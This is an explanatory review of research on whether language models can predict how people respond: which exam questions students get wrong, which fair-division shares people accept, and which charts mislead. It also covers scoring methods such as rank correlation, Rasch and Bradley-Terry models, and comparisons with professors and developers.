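# Can AI systems reliably judge what humans will find fair, hard or misleading?

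## What would it mean for an AI to judge what people find hard, fair or misleading?

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that learns from text and answers prompts. Most tests of these systems measure what they can do themselves, such as solve an equation or write a working program. A smaller body of research measures how well they predict people's responses, such as which exam questions students will miss, which division of goods the parties will accept, or which chart will mislead readers. Teachers, mediators and designers make such predictions all the time, and usually check them by trying the material out on people, which takes time and money. A model could save much of both if it predicted well, but would add to both if it made bad predictions in confident prose.

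### An exam question, a treasure and a bar chart

In 1978 a US national assessment asked more than 20,000 eighth graders (13- and 14-year-olds) whether 12/13 + 7/8 is closest to 1, 2, 19 or 21. Each fraction is slightly less than 1, so the answer is 2. Only 24% of the students chose it, according to *Hard Lessons* (Siegler and Lortie-Forgues, 2017). When researchers asked 48 eighth graders the same question in 2014, 27% got it right. The most common answers in 1978 were 19 and 21, according to *The Sleep of Reason Produces Monsters* (Siegler, Im and colleagues). These are the sums of the numerators (12 + 7) and the denominators (13 + 8), so the students were not guessing blindly, even though their score was close to the 25% that blind guessing would give. An adult comfortable with fractions would probably call the question easy.

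The division of goods comes from *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026). You are one of four pirates who have found ten objects, which you value at $236 in all. You get a trophy and a jacket, worth $73 to you, and the other three split the rest in a way you cannot see. Is your share acceptable? It passes a standard formal test, proportionality, which requires that each of *n* people get at least 1/*n* of the total value as that person reckons it, in this case $59. People's judgments do not always match the test. In the experiment that supplied the human data, reported in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025), participants accepted 85% of proportional shares. They also accepted 78% of shares that fell short of proportionality by no more than the value of one object, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically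 significant.

Suppose a firm's sales rise from 50 to 52 and the vertical axis of its bar chart starts at 48. Every number on the chart is true, but the second bar is twice as tall as the first for an increase of only 4%. Yang, Restrepo and Stanley (2019), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, ran five studies of bar charts with cut axes, and 83.5% of their participants saw the differences as larger than they otherwise would have. Teaching people about the trick did not eliminate the effect. Skill at reading graphs did not predict how strongly a person was misled, and PhD students were misled too.

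### The object, the model and the people

Each of these cases contains three separate facts, and a good deal of confusion comes from taking one for another.

| | Property of the object | The model's own response | People's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction question | The sum is about 1.8, so 2 is correct | The model picks 2, or fails to | 24% of US eighth graders pick 2; more pick 19 or 21 |
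| Treasure | $73 is more than a quarter of $236 | The model, in the pirate's role, accepts or refuses | Some proportion of human participants accept |
| Bar chart | The axis starts above zero | The model misreads the chart, or reads it correctly | Some proportion of viewers overestimate the difference |

Only a forecast of the last column, for a stated group of people, counts as judging what people find hard, fair or misleading.

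How people respond to something depends on more than its own properties. The clearest evidence comes from the ultimatum game, a standard economics experiment in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. *Know your neighbor* notes that receivers typically reject offers below 20% of the sum, even though accepting would leave them with more money. In the experiments in *Fairness overrides reputation*, receivers faced the same split, eight for the proposer and two for them, while the researchers varied what else the proposer could have offered. Receivers rejected the split most often when the alternative was an even split, and significantly less often when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all ten, so a formula based only on the amounts offered could not have predicted the difference.

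The same is true of charts. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (2019) presents cases where cutting the axis helps the reader and cases where it does harm, depending on what the chart is for. (A fever chart that started at zero degrees would make a dangerous rise in temperature hard to see.) So "misleading" has to mean likely to leave a given audience with a false belief, whether or not any statement on the page is false. A list of suspicious features is at best a clue to whether something will mislead.

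It is easier to mistake a model's own response for a forecast of how people will respond, because the two kinds of result look alike. The experiment in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 1,600 pairs of charts, one faithful and one misleading version of the same data, and measured how far the misleading version shifted the answers of ten models that can read images. This shows whether the models are misled, but a model that was never misled might still not know which charts mislead people. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, found that three leading models, now about a year old, read charts better than people do but did poorly when asked, without hints, whether a chart was misleading. That task is closer to judging what misleads people, but its answer key lists features of the chart, such as a doctored axis, and not what people believed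 after seeing it. Measuring those beliefs requires something like the human test in *ChartAttack* (2026), in which a control group answered questions about correct charts while another group saw misleading ones. An AI judging what misleads people would need to predict the gap between the two groups' answers.

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested over 20 models on exam questions and distinguishes two roles. As an "observer", the model sees a question with its correct answer and estimates how difficult students found it, while as an "actor" it takes the test itself. The pirate study falls between the two. Han and colleagues asked each model whether it would accept the share itself, not what people would do, and then compared its verdict with that of a person who had seen the same scenario. Agreement in such a test is decent evidence that a model can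 stand in for people, but only indirect evidence that it can forecast what they would do.

### What people do and what they say

Researchers can measure how people respond to something by recording outcomes, such as the share who answer correctly, the buttons they click by mistake, or the false beliefs they hold after reading. They can also ask people how hard, fair or clear they found it. A forecast can match one of these measures but not the other.

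In a study of fraction problems that Siegler and colleagues review, sixth and eighth graders were not much more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones. Their confidence would have been a poor guide to which problems they got wrong.

In fairness research, how fair people rate an offer and whether they accept it can move in opposite directions. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* describes an experiment with splits of ¥50, some in the ultimatum game and some in a variant where a refusal does not punish the proposer. Participants rejected unequal offers more often in the ultimatum game, yet they rated the offers there as fairer, whether they had accepted them or not. Anyone who inferred the rejections from the ratings would have got the comparison between the two games backwards.

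The pirate scenario has a milder version of the problem. People said their share was acceptable 73% of the time, but when asked whether they would keep it or swap it for another pirate's, only 31% kept it. Hosseini and colleagues treat a refusal to swap as an implicit sign that the person finds the share fair, and it looks more like behaviour than a yes or no does. But no treasure changed hands, and every participant earned a flat dollar whatever they chose. Since neither figure is the single human verdict, "perceived fairness", meaning whether the people affected say that an outcome or procedure is fair, can be predicted only once the question they are asked is specified.

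### Two ways to ask a model

The obvious method is direct judgement, in which the researcher asks the model how people will respond. The alternative is to use simulated respondents, in which the researcher tells the model to answer as a given kind of person, repeats this many times, and counts the answers as if people had given them.

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, tested both methods on 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the US national assessment that produced the fraction question. For direct judgement, they asked models what percentage of students in a grade would answer correctly. For the simulation, they had models role-play classrooms of up to 300 students (25% "below basic" in skill, 35% "basic", 25% "proficient" and 15% "advanced") and marked each answer right or wrong. The direct estimates had almost no relation to the real results,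 while the simulated classrooms predicted them far better.

They were much worse at predicting which wrong answers students choose. The most popular wrong answer in the simulated class matched the most popular one among real students on only about 31% to 47% of items. Acquaye and colleagues set chance at 25% for a question with four options, but only three of those are wrong, so picking a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. A model could predict the 24% on the fraction question without being able to explain why students choose 19 and 21, which is what a teacher would most want to know.

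### Scoring a forecast

The simplest measure of empirical difficulty, that is, how hard an item (one test question) proved for real test-takers, is the share who got it right. Its weakness is that it depends on who sat the test, since a strong class makes every item look easy. The Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing, separates the two. It places each person's ability and each item's difficulty on one scale, and gives the chance of a correct answer as

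P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, and falls to 27% when it is one unit below. Researchers fit the model by finding the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded right and wrong answers most probable. The formula ignores guessing, so a weak student's chance can fall towards zero, even though a student who knows nothing would still get a quarter of four-option questions right. The formula can be fitted to anyone's answers, including a machine's. Li and colleagues also fitted it to the AI models' own test results to get a difficulty for machines, which is on the same scale as the human difficulty and has the same name but may be very different.

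Researchers often compare forecasts with results using rank correlation (Spearman's rho), which measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It doesn't measure how far the forecasts are from the results.

| Item | True share correct | Model's forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
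| B | 0.75 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.82 | +0.22 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.75 | +0.30 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.40 |

The model ranks the items correctly except that it swaps B and C. With no tied ranks, rho is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. B and C are each one place out, so rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90, which most people would consider excellent. But the model's mean absolute error is about 20 percentage points, and its forecast for the hardest item is off by 40. Someone who knew only the average and predicted 60% for every item would do better, with a mean absolute error of 18 points.

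These forecasts are compressed, meaning that they vary less than the human results and miss the extremes. The true shares span 60 points and the forecasts only 15. The forecasts are also too optimistic about the students. Li and colleagues found both faults in real data. They chose rank correlation as their measure partly because it ignores shifts of scale and can handle tests that label items only as easy, medium or hard. Those are fair reasons. Compressed forecasts can still be used to arrange questions from easy to hard, but not to set a pass mark.

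Yes-or-no judgements need another kind of score. Han and colleagues give the example of a share that three out of four people accept, judged by a model that accepts it every time. The model agrees with the majority answer 100% of the time and with the individuals 75% of the time. No fixed answer could do better than 75%, because the people disagree with each other. This limit is the disagreement ceiling. A score of 60% is close to the best possible if the ceiling is 62%, but far below it if the ceiling is 95%. One way to avoid this limit is to ask the model what proportion of people will accept. The answer "three in four" can be exactly right, and it includes the quarter who refuse, which matters if their refusal would prevent a deal.

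The number of people tested limits how precisely a forecast of a proportion can be checked. With 48 students, a result of 27% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 14% to 40%, so it would not show that a forecast of 35% was wrong. With 20,000 students, the margin of error is under one percentage point.

### What "reliable" has to include

Accuracy means little without a human baseline, which is how well people such as teachers or designers make the same predictions. A rank correlation of 0.5 would be impressive if experienced teachers managed 0.4 but disappointing if they managed 0.8. The forecasts should also be calibrated, which means that across all the items a model expects 70% of students to pass, the average pass rate should be about 70%. The model in the invented example orders the items well but is badly calibrated on the hard ones.

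An AI's forecast should also stay the same when a researcher rewords the prompt without changing anything for the people concerned, and change as people's answers do when they face a different question. In the pirate experiments, changing the question from "is this acceptable?" to "would you swap?" cut the human rate from 73% to 31%. The same change raised the rate for one model, DeepSeek-R1, from 25% to 46%, so using it as a stand-in for people would have predicted a shift in the wrong direction.

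Finally, a forecast has to be valid for the particular group in question, rather than for people in general. The human pirates were 150 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, all in the United States or Canada. Even the difficulty of fractions depends partly on where a child goes to school. Siegler and Lortie-Forgues cite a count in which a widely used US textbook series had 54 fraction-division exercises for fifth and sixth graders, and a Korean series had 440. A model that had learned American students' error rates perfectly might predict Korean students' error rates badly.

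Training and supervising AI places some of the heaviest demands on such forecasts. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Developers train a reward model to predict those ratings so that its predictions can serve as the training signal, which means that a reward model already forecasts what people say. Manipulation means influencing people in ways that exploit their errors or bypass their judgement, and a dependable forecast of which chart will fool whom would help anyone who planned to manipulate people.

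## How well do models predict which test questions people get wrong?

Exam boards want to forecast difficulty partly because trying out a new licensing question on examinees risks leaking it. They also record which examinees answered each question correctly, so researchers can check forecasts against thousands of real answers. In most of the studies below, the researchers used direct judgement.

### Twenty-one models, four exams

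Li and colleagues tested direct judgement on 4,183 questions from the US medical licensing exam (USMLE), a set of Cambridge English reading tests, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, which US colleges use for admissions. More than 300 medical students had answered each medical question. The SAT questions were labelled only as easy, medium or hard, but this lowers the maximum possible score only slightly. With three equal groups, a perfect ordering would still score about 0.94. The 21 models acted as observers and were given the correct answers, but no examples or data about the students.

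The average rank correlation with the real difficulties was 0.28.

| Exam | Questions | Average correlation | Best model | All questions: share that over 90% of models solved | Hardest third for people: share that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | GPT-5, 0.36 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.30 | GPT-4.1, 0.49 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
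| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | DeepSeek-R1, 0.50 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | Qwen2.5-32B, 0.56 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

GPT-4.1 did best overall, averaging 0.44 across the four exams. GPT-5, which is newer and better at solving the questions itself, averaged 0.34. It ranked first of all 21 models on the medical questions but third from the bottom on SAT maths, scoring 0.25.

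Part of the problem was that forecasts were bunched towards the easy end of the scale, as described earlier. The models also made similar mistakes. Their forecasts agreed with each other more than with the students' results, especially among the stronger models, so pooling them cancels less error than if their mistakes were independent. Li and colleagues pooled the forecasts, adding models from best to worst. On SAT maths, the correlation with students' results rose from 0.56 to 0.66 with 14 models and then fell. On the medical exam, it began to fall almost immediately.

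Li and colleagues blame a "curse of knowledge", the difficulty experts have in imagining not knowing something. To test this, they had the models take the exams themselves (last two columns of the table). More than 90% of the models solved 70.4% of the medical questions that students found hardest, which is barely below the figure for all the medical questions. Student difficulty is therefore almost no help in predicting which medical questions a model will get wrong. In SAT maths the two figures are much further apart, which means that models and students struggle with at least some of the same questions.

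The researchers also used their Rasch model to compare how difficult the questions were for AI models and for people. The correlations ran from 0.13 in medicine to 0.39 in SAT maths. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' own performance matches people's even less well than their forecasts do. This is true of a good forecaster such as GPT-4.1, but the four correlations are within about 0.02 of the averages in the table. The typical model's forecast therefore predicted human difficulty about as well as a record of which questions AI models get wrong.

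Telling models to pretend they know less, one possible remedy if knowledge is the problem, had little effect on their exam scores when Li and colleagues tried it. They told the models to act as weak, average or strong students, and deliberately left each model to work out what such a student would be like. Scores typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 solved 92.4% of the SAT maths questions with no role, 91.4% as a weak student and 92.3% as a strong one. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the medical exam when told to act as a weak student.

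Any one of these roles could raise or lower a model's correlation, with no clear pattern, but averaging a model's forecasts over all the prompts usually helped. The overall correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to noise cancelling out. Their exam scores support this explanation, since a model that still solves 91% of the questions is not simulating a struggling student.

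In their last test, Li and colleagues examined whether models can predict their own errors. They paired a question the model got wrong with one it got right, and measured how often the model had rated the first as harder. Guessing would give 50%. The average was 56%, and GPT-5 reached 67%. Li and colleagues call this a critical lack of introspection, which overstates the result. The models had rated how hard each question was for students, and were never asked whether they would get it wrong themselves. On the medical exam, where difficulty for humans and difficulty for models are almost unrelated, a model that judged difficulty for students perfectly would also have scored close to 50%.

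### Newer models on medical questions

The difficulty of medical questions is hard to predict, partly because of how they are written. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) explain in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* that people who write licensing questions follow rules against padding, needless complexity and wording that gives the answer away. These rules remove the surface features that a program could learn from. In a 2024 competition to predict the difficulty of USMLE questions, 17 teams entered and the best system reached a rank correlation of 0.25. Its typical error was only about 4% smaller than that of a program that guessed the average every time.

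In a second study, *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), the same three researchers, Xiong, Walker and Jiang, gave 12 more recent models the competition's 201 test questions and 158 from the US licensing exam for physician assistants (PANCE). They asked each model to place every question on a scale from 0 (the easiest in the bank) to 100 (the hardest).

| Model | USMLE | PANCE |
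|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.10 | 0.21 |

A general-purpose model with no special training now does far better on those 201 questions than the system that won the 2024 competition. MedGemma, which Google trained on medical material, came last on the USMLE questions. Claude Opus 5 may also be a better judge than GPT-5, which scored 0.36 in the earlier study, but this is less certain. Claude's correlation of 0.44 is based on only 201 questions, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.32 to 0.55, and the two studies worded their prompts differently.

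Models still underestimate how hard the questions are. The questions are spread fairly evenly over the scale, so ratings should average about 50. Claude Opus 5 averaged 25 on the USMLE questions and 20 on PANCE. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 19 on USMLE and 12 on PANCE, and never rated a PANCE question above 58. Gemma 4 used only ten different numbers for the 201 USMLE questions.

Xiong and colleagues studied why questions are hard as well as how well models could rank them. They showed Claude Opus 5 several hundred other questions along with their real difficulty, and had it describe what separates the hard ones from the easy ones. Length, laboratory tables and pictures mattered little. In the easiest questions, all the clues pointed to one answer. In one hard question, a woman who has been binge drinking is barely responsive, which suggests a breathing tube, but she still has her gag reflex, so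 the right choice is intravenous fluids. Other questions were hard only because they required knowing an obscure fact. One asks which condition in a patient's history rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, which test takers can't work out from the case alone. The model's guidance for PANCE includes a warning not to rate such a question as easy just because the fact is elementary for a language model.

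Giving the judges this description did not improve their forecasts. Their ratings spread over more of the scale, but all five commercial models ranked the questions slightly or considerably worse on both exams. Claude Opus 5, working from its own description, fell from 0.443 to 0.436 on the USMLE questions. The description may still be right about what makes questions hard, though no medical educator has checked it, and Xiong and colleagues offer it as a set of hypotheses. A model can apparently write a sensible account of difficulty without being able to use it to rank new questions by difficulty.

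### Why the results differ so much

Results were closer to the low end for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, tested ten models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on 1,031 ENEM questions with up to eight styles of prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest correlation, 0.37. Every model rated the questions as too easy, most by about one point on a ten-point scale and OpenAI's o3 by about three. Giving every question the average rating would have produced a typical error of 1.19 points, and no model got below 1.40. The model with the lowest error, a small version of Llama, achieved it by rating most questions near the middle, and its correlation was only 0.10.

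Correlations were higher in a 2026 experiment in which researchers gave 32 arithmetic questions to 770 Indonesian undergraduates and had four AI systems rate each question from 1 to 100. The correlations ranged from 0.52 for Microsoft Copilot to 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, all above the best medical result of 0.49. With so few questions, however, the true correlation for Copilot could easily be 0.25 or 0.7.

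The spread of difficulty in each test probably accounts for much of the contrast. Suppose a forecaster's errors are random and have the same typical size on every test. If the real difficulties vary twice as much as the errors, forecasts and results will correlate at 0.89. If they vary half as much, the correlation will be 0.45. The Indonesian test ran from sums with whole numbers to the division of fractions, topics that schools teach over about five years, so putting the questions in curriculum order would predict much of their difficulty. The questions on a licensing exam are all meant for people who have just finished the same training, so their difficulty probably varies less.

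The AI systems in the arithmetic experiment repeatedly underrated the difficulty of fraction questions. They gave 12/13 + 7/8, the sum from the 1978 assessment, an average difficulty of 13 out of 100, but only 38% of the undergraduates got it right, and 19 and 21 were again the common wrong answers. They gave 100 ÷ ½ an average of 12, but only 34% got it right, and many answered 50. The researchers think the systems rated questions by how early schools teach the topic, and so missed the misconceptions that people carry into adulthood. This explanation is plausible for the fraction questions, but there were only 11 of them.

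Accuracy also varies by subject, but the pattern differs between studies. Mathematics was the easiest subject to predict in Li and colleagues' study but had the largest prediction errors in Brant and colleagues' Brazilian study. The Brazilian mathematics questions often depend on visuals (62.5% have a diagram, table or other visual), and the models were given written descriptions instead, some of which contained mistakes. Brazilian students found the mathematics questions with visuals easier than those without, but the models rated the two kinds as equally hard. This difference may be due more to the descriptions than to the models' grasp of students.

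Prediction accuracy may also depend on who takes the test. Of the 12 models in the medical study, 11 forecast PANCE better than USMLE, but the exams differ in both examinees and questions, and nobody has separated the two effects. Brant and colleagues tested the effect of the examinees more directly by telling four models which of seven countries the students came from. The ratings shifted only a little, and the shifts varied by model. If a teacher's class differs from the average one, saying so in the prompt probably won't fix the forecast.

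Newer models made better predictions on medical questions, but not consistently on maths. In Li and colleagues' study, the correlation on the USMLE questions rose with successive OpenAI models, from 0.09 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.19 for GPT-4o, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for GPT-5. On SAT maths, the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.40 to 0.55, then fell to 0.48 and 0.25.

### How well do people do?

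Whether a correlation of 0.4 is poor depends on how well teachers would do, but none of the studies discussed so far collected forecasts from teachers or professional question writers. Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025) did so in *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*. They asked three professors to estimate what percentage of students had correctly answered each of 112 true-or-false questions from two University of Groningen courses, one on neural networks and one on machine learning. The professors knew the field and the kind of student, but had not taught these courses. Each spent a little over two hours on the estimates.

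| Forecaster | Neural networks | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Professor 1 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Professor 2 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Professor 3 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5, one question at a time | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5, all questions together | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The professors' rank correlations are very poor, and averaging the three forecasts did not help. Professor 3, who did best on neural networks, declined to judge 16 of the 59 questions on that topic for lack of specific knowledge. Zotos and colleagues cite similar results from an older study by van de Watering and van der Rijt, in which teachers correctly judged the difficulty of only a small proportion of questions.

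Gemini 2.5 beat all three professors when it saw one question at a time, but it fell behind two of them on the machine learning exam when it saw the whole set together, as the professors had. With only 59 questions, a measured correlation of 0.28 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. Neither the professors nor Gemini predicted the percentage of students who would answer each question correctly as accurately as a program that always guessed the course average, which it had learned from other questions. True-or-false questions are hard for both professors and models to judge, because a student who knows nothing still has an even chance of answering correctly.

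The "may" in the paper's title is about right. The baseline for teachers seems to be low, and a model that reaches 0.3 or 0.4 is probably no worse than an informed academic who has not taught the class. But an exam board would ask a teacher who has marked that class's homework all year, or a professional who has spent a decade writing licensing questions and seeing the results, and it is unclear whether the model would beat either of them.

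A harder test, from outside education, compared a model with software developers. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, wanted to use Claude to estimate how long people's work would take without AI, so it checked Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects with recorded completion times. The model saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took. Even so, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, against 0.50 for the developers' estimates. The gap was wider, 0.46 against 0.67, when measured by the correlation of the logarithms of the times, which also takes account of how far apart the times are.

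Claude's estimates were compressed here too. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Overall, its estimates tended to be too long, perhaps because its training data may include many accounts of software projects that overran. Models rate exam questions as too easy, so they don't underestimate human difficulty in every setting. When Anthropic varied the wording of the prompt, Claude's estimates for real conversations changed little, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. This shows that the estimates are stable, but not that they are accurate.

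### Do better solvers make worse judges?

Models may get worse at judging human difficulty as they get better at solving problems, as the curse of knowledge would lead us to expect. A result in *The answer may vary* (Buhl, 2025) seems to confirm this. Five models each answered 60 anaesthesiology questions 100 times, and Buhl compared how often they got each question right with the results of doctors in specialist training. Three models showed a weak correlation with the doctors, of 0.28 to 0.29, while the two highest-scoring models showed none.

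Buhl's finding is a reason to be wary of using strong models as stand-ins for examinees, but it doesn't show how well models can predict which questions people will get wrong, because these models were only taking the test. When a model gets nearly everything right, it makes too few errors to reveal much about what people find difficult, so some loss of correlation is almost inevitable. Sixty questions are also too few to establish that a correlation of 0.28 differs much from zero, let alone that two groups of models differ from each other.

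The best evidence on direct judgement comes from Li and colleagues' tables, which show that models that solve more exam questions also tend to forecast difficulty better. Across the 21 models, the rank correlation between the two abilities is about 0.86, and the two Llama 2 models were among the worst at both. Among the nine models that solved more than 90% of the questions, however, the correlation drops to about 0.18. GPT-5 solved the most questions but ranks only tenth of the 21 at forecasting difficulty. Solving ability seems to be necessary up to a point, after which more of it does not improve forecasts.

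In most other comparisons between generations, the newer model did better. Gemini 2.5 beat Gemini 2.0 on both Groningen exams, whichever way Zotos and colleagues presented the questions. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated task times better than Claude Sonnet 4. On the medical questions, the most recent commercial models did better than nearly all the others, but Xiong and colleagues did not report how many of the questions each model could solve, so it is unclear whether the newer models did better because they could solve more of them. In the Brazilian results, however, o3 and Phi-4, a much smaller model from Microsoft, both scored 0.31.

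The curse of knowledge still has some effect on how hard models expect questions to be overall. On the USMLE questions, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and MedGemma gave average ratings of 49 to 55, which is almost exactly right, but could hardly distinguish hard questions from easy ones. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the questions much better but rated nearly all of them as easy. In Brazil, o3 overestimated how well test-takers would do by more than any of the other nine models. An exam board could correct a constant bias like this with a small amount of data from real examinees, but a bad ranking has no such simple fix.

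None of these studies tested the strongest models now on the market, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models have been tested only on medical questions. GPT-5 ranked first among the 21 models on only one of Li and colleagues' four exams, the medical one, so it is unclear whether the newer models would do as poorly as GPT-5 did on SAT maths.

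## Which methods improve predictions of difficulty?

Asking a model directly how hard a question is takes one prompt but usually gives a mediocre prediction. Researchers have got better predictions from similar models by having them act as students, compare questions in pairs, or learn from real students' answers, though these methods need more computing or data.

### A simulated classroom

The largest reported gain over direct judgement comes from Acquaye and colleagues, who used AI to role-play classrooms of 300 students answering 631 maths questions. Their prompts described the four skill levels in the national assessment's own terms. They predicted each question's difficulty from the share of the class that picked the right option.

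The researchers also fitted a Rasch model to the answers, with one ability for each skill group and one difficulty for each question. As expected, the estimated abilities rose from the lowest group to the highest. Because every simulated student in a grade answers every question, the Rasch difficulties rank the questions exactly as the share of correct answers does. Fitting the model therefore gives a more useful scale but can't improve the ranking.

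The forecasts correlated with the real results at 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for grades 4, 8 and 12. These figures come from averaging three of Google's open Gemma models. The researchers chose those models because they had done well on these same questions, so the figures are slightly inflated. Averaging all ten models gave 0.73, 0.72 and 0.74, which is still very good.

When Acquaye and colleagues asked the same ten models and GPT-4o what percentage of students would answer correctly, no correlation exceeded 0.15. This is surprisingly low for Qwen2.5-32B, which reached 0.56 when Li and colleagues asked it to judge the difficulty of SAT maths questions directly. That was the best result of 21 models. Li and colleagues had shown it the correct answers, whereas the prompt Acquaye and colleagues published doesn't mention one. A better direct prompt might have closed part of the gap.

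| Model | Questions it solves itself | Correlation of its simulated class with real results (mean of three grades) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74% | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.60 |

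Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models weaker at maths make better simulated students. Their reasoning is sound up to a point, since if all 300 simulated students get two questions right, their answers can't show which one is harder. But the table only partly supports the conclusion. Among the Gemma models, the weakest solver produced the worst simulated class, and the strongest solver's class was as good as any. Llama 3.1 8B, which solves about as many questions as Gemma 3 27B, produced the worst class of all.

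Llama's answers suggest why. One question asks which expression does not equal 2 × 5 × 8. Llama's "below basic" student wrongly works out the product as 40 but still picks the right option. Its "proficient" student calculates correctly and says the answer is A, but picks B, which is right. In both cases, the mistake appears in the explanation but not in the option picked. So a model has to be able to miss hard questions, and the role it plays has to affect which option it picks.

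With Gemma 2 9B, giving 50 simulated students varied first names improved predictions at least as much as increasing their number to 300. The correlations for 50 anonymous students were 0.62, 0.57 and 0.67. Using 300 anonymous students raised them to 0.69, 0.61 and 0.74, while giving the 50 students names drawn from four ethnic groups and both sexes raised them to 0.72, 0.66 and 0.74. Giving everyone the same name made little difference. Nobody knows why variety helps. The names may just make the prompts different enough for the answers to vary, or the model's answers may reflect stereotypes about who is good at maths, which would be a bad reason for predictions to improve.

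A simulated class of 300 produces about 189,000 answers to the 631 questions. Generating them took a small Gemma model four to five hours on one graphics card, and Llama 3.3 70B up to 48 hours on four. Both take less time and money than a trial with real students, which can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

A second test in the same paper is the main reason for caution. On 150 questions from Eedi, a British maths platform, Gemma 2 9B's class of 300 reached only 0.31, less than half its average on the American questions. A model trained on Eedi's own data did slightly worse (0.28), so these questions may be hard for any method to predict. Still, a developer who read only the headline figures would have expected more than 0.7.

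### Asking which of two questions is harder

A judge who can't say whether 40% or 60% of students will pass a question may still be able to say that it is harder than another one. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such comparisons into a scale. It gives each item a difficulty *d*, and the chance that a judge calls item *i* harder than item *j* is

P(i harder than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(dᵢ − dⱼ)))

This is the Rasch formula with a second question in place of the student. It uses only the differences between items' values, so the analyst has to set one item's value, or the sum of all the values, to zero, as *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) explains.

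Suppose a judge compares each pair of three questions 15 times. It calls B harder than C 10 times, A harder than B 10 times, and A harder than C 12 times. The odds of B being judged harder than C are 10 to 5, or 2 to 1, so if C's difficulty is set at 0, B's is the natural logarithm of 2, which is 0.69. The odds of A over B are the same, which puts A another 0.69 higher, at 1.39. The formula then gives A a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.39)), or 80%, of being judged harder than C, which matches the 12 out of 15. Real judgements never fit this exactly, so software looks for the difficulties that make the whole set of judgements most probable. Not every pair has to be compared, because the first two results alone would have placed A above C at about the right distance.

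That saving matters for a large bank of questions such as the USMLE set, whose 667 questions make 222,111 possible pairs. In their study of models as judges and examinees, Xiong and colleagues used 13,520 of these pairs, about 6%, so that each question was compared with roughly 40 others. Six open models judged each selected pair twice, once in each order, because a model may favour whichever question comes first. If the verdict changed with the order, each question got half a win.

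Gemma 4 31B was the best judge. It was right on 64% of the USMLE pairs, and on more than 80% of those furthest apart in difficulty, but it reversed its answer on about 17% of all the pairs. Combining these somewhat unreliable judgments gave rank correlations of 0.42 on USMLE and 0.44 on PANCE, compared with 0.35 and 0.41 when the same model rated each question on its own. Comparing questions worked better than rating them individually in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and exam.

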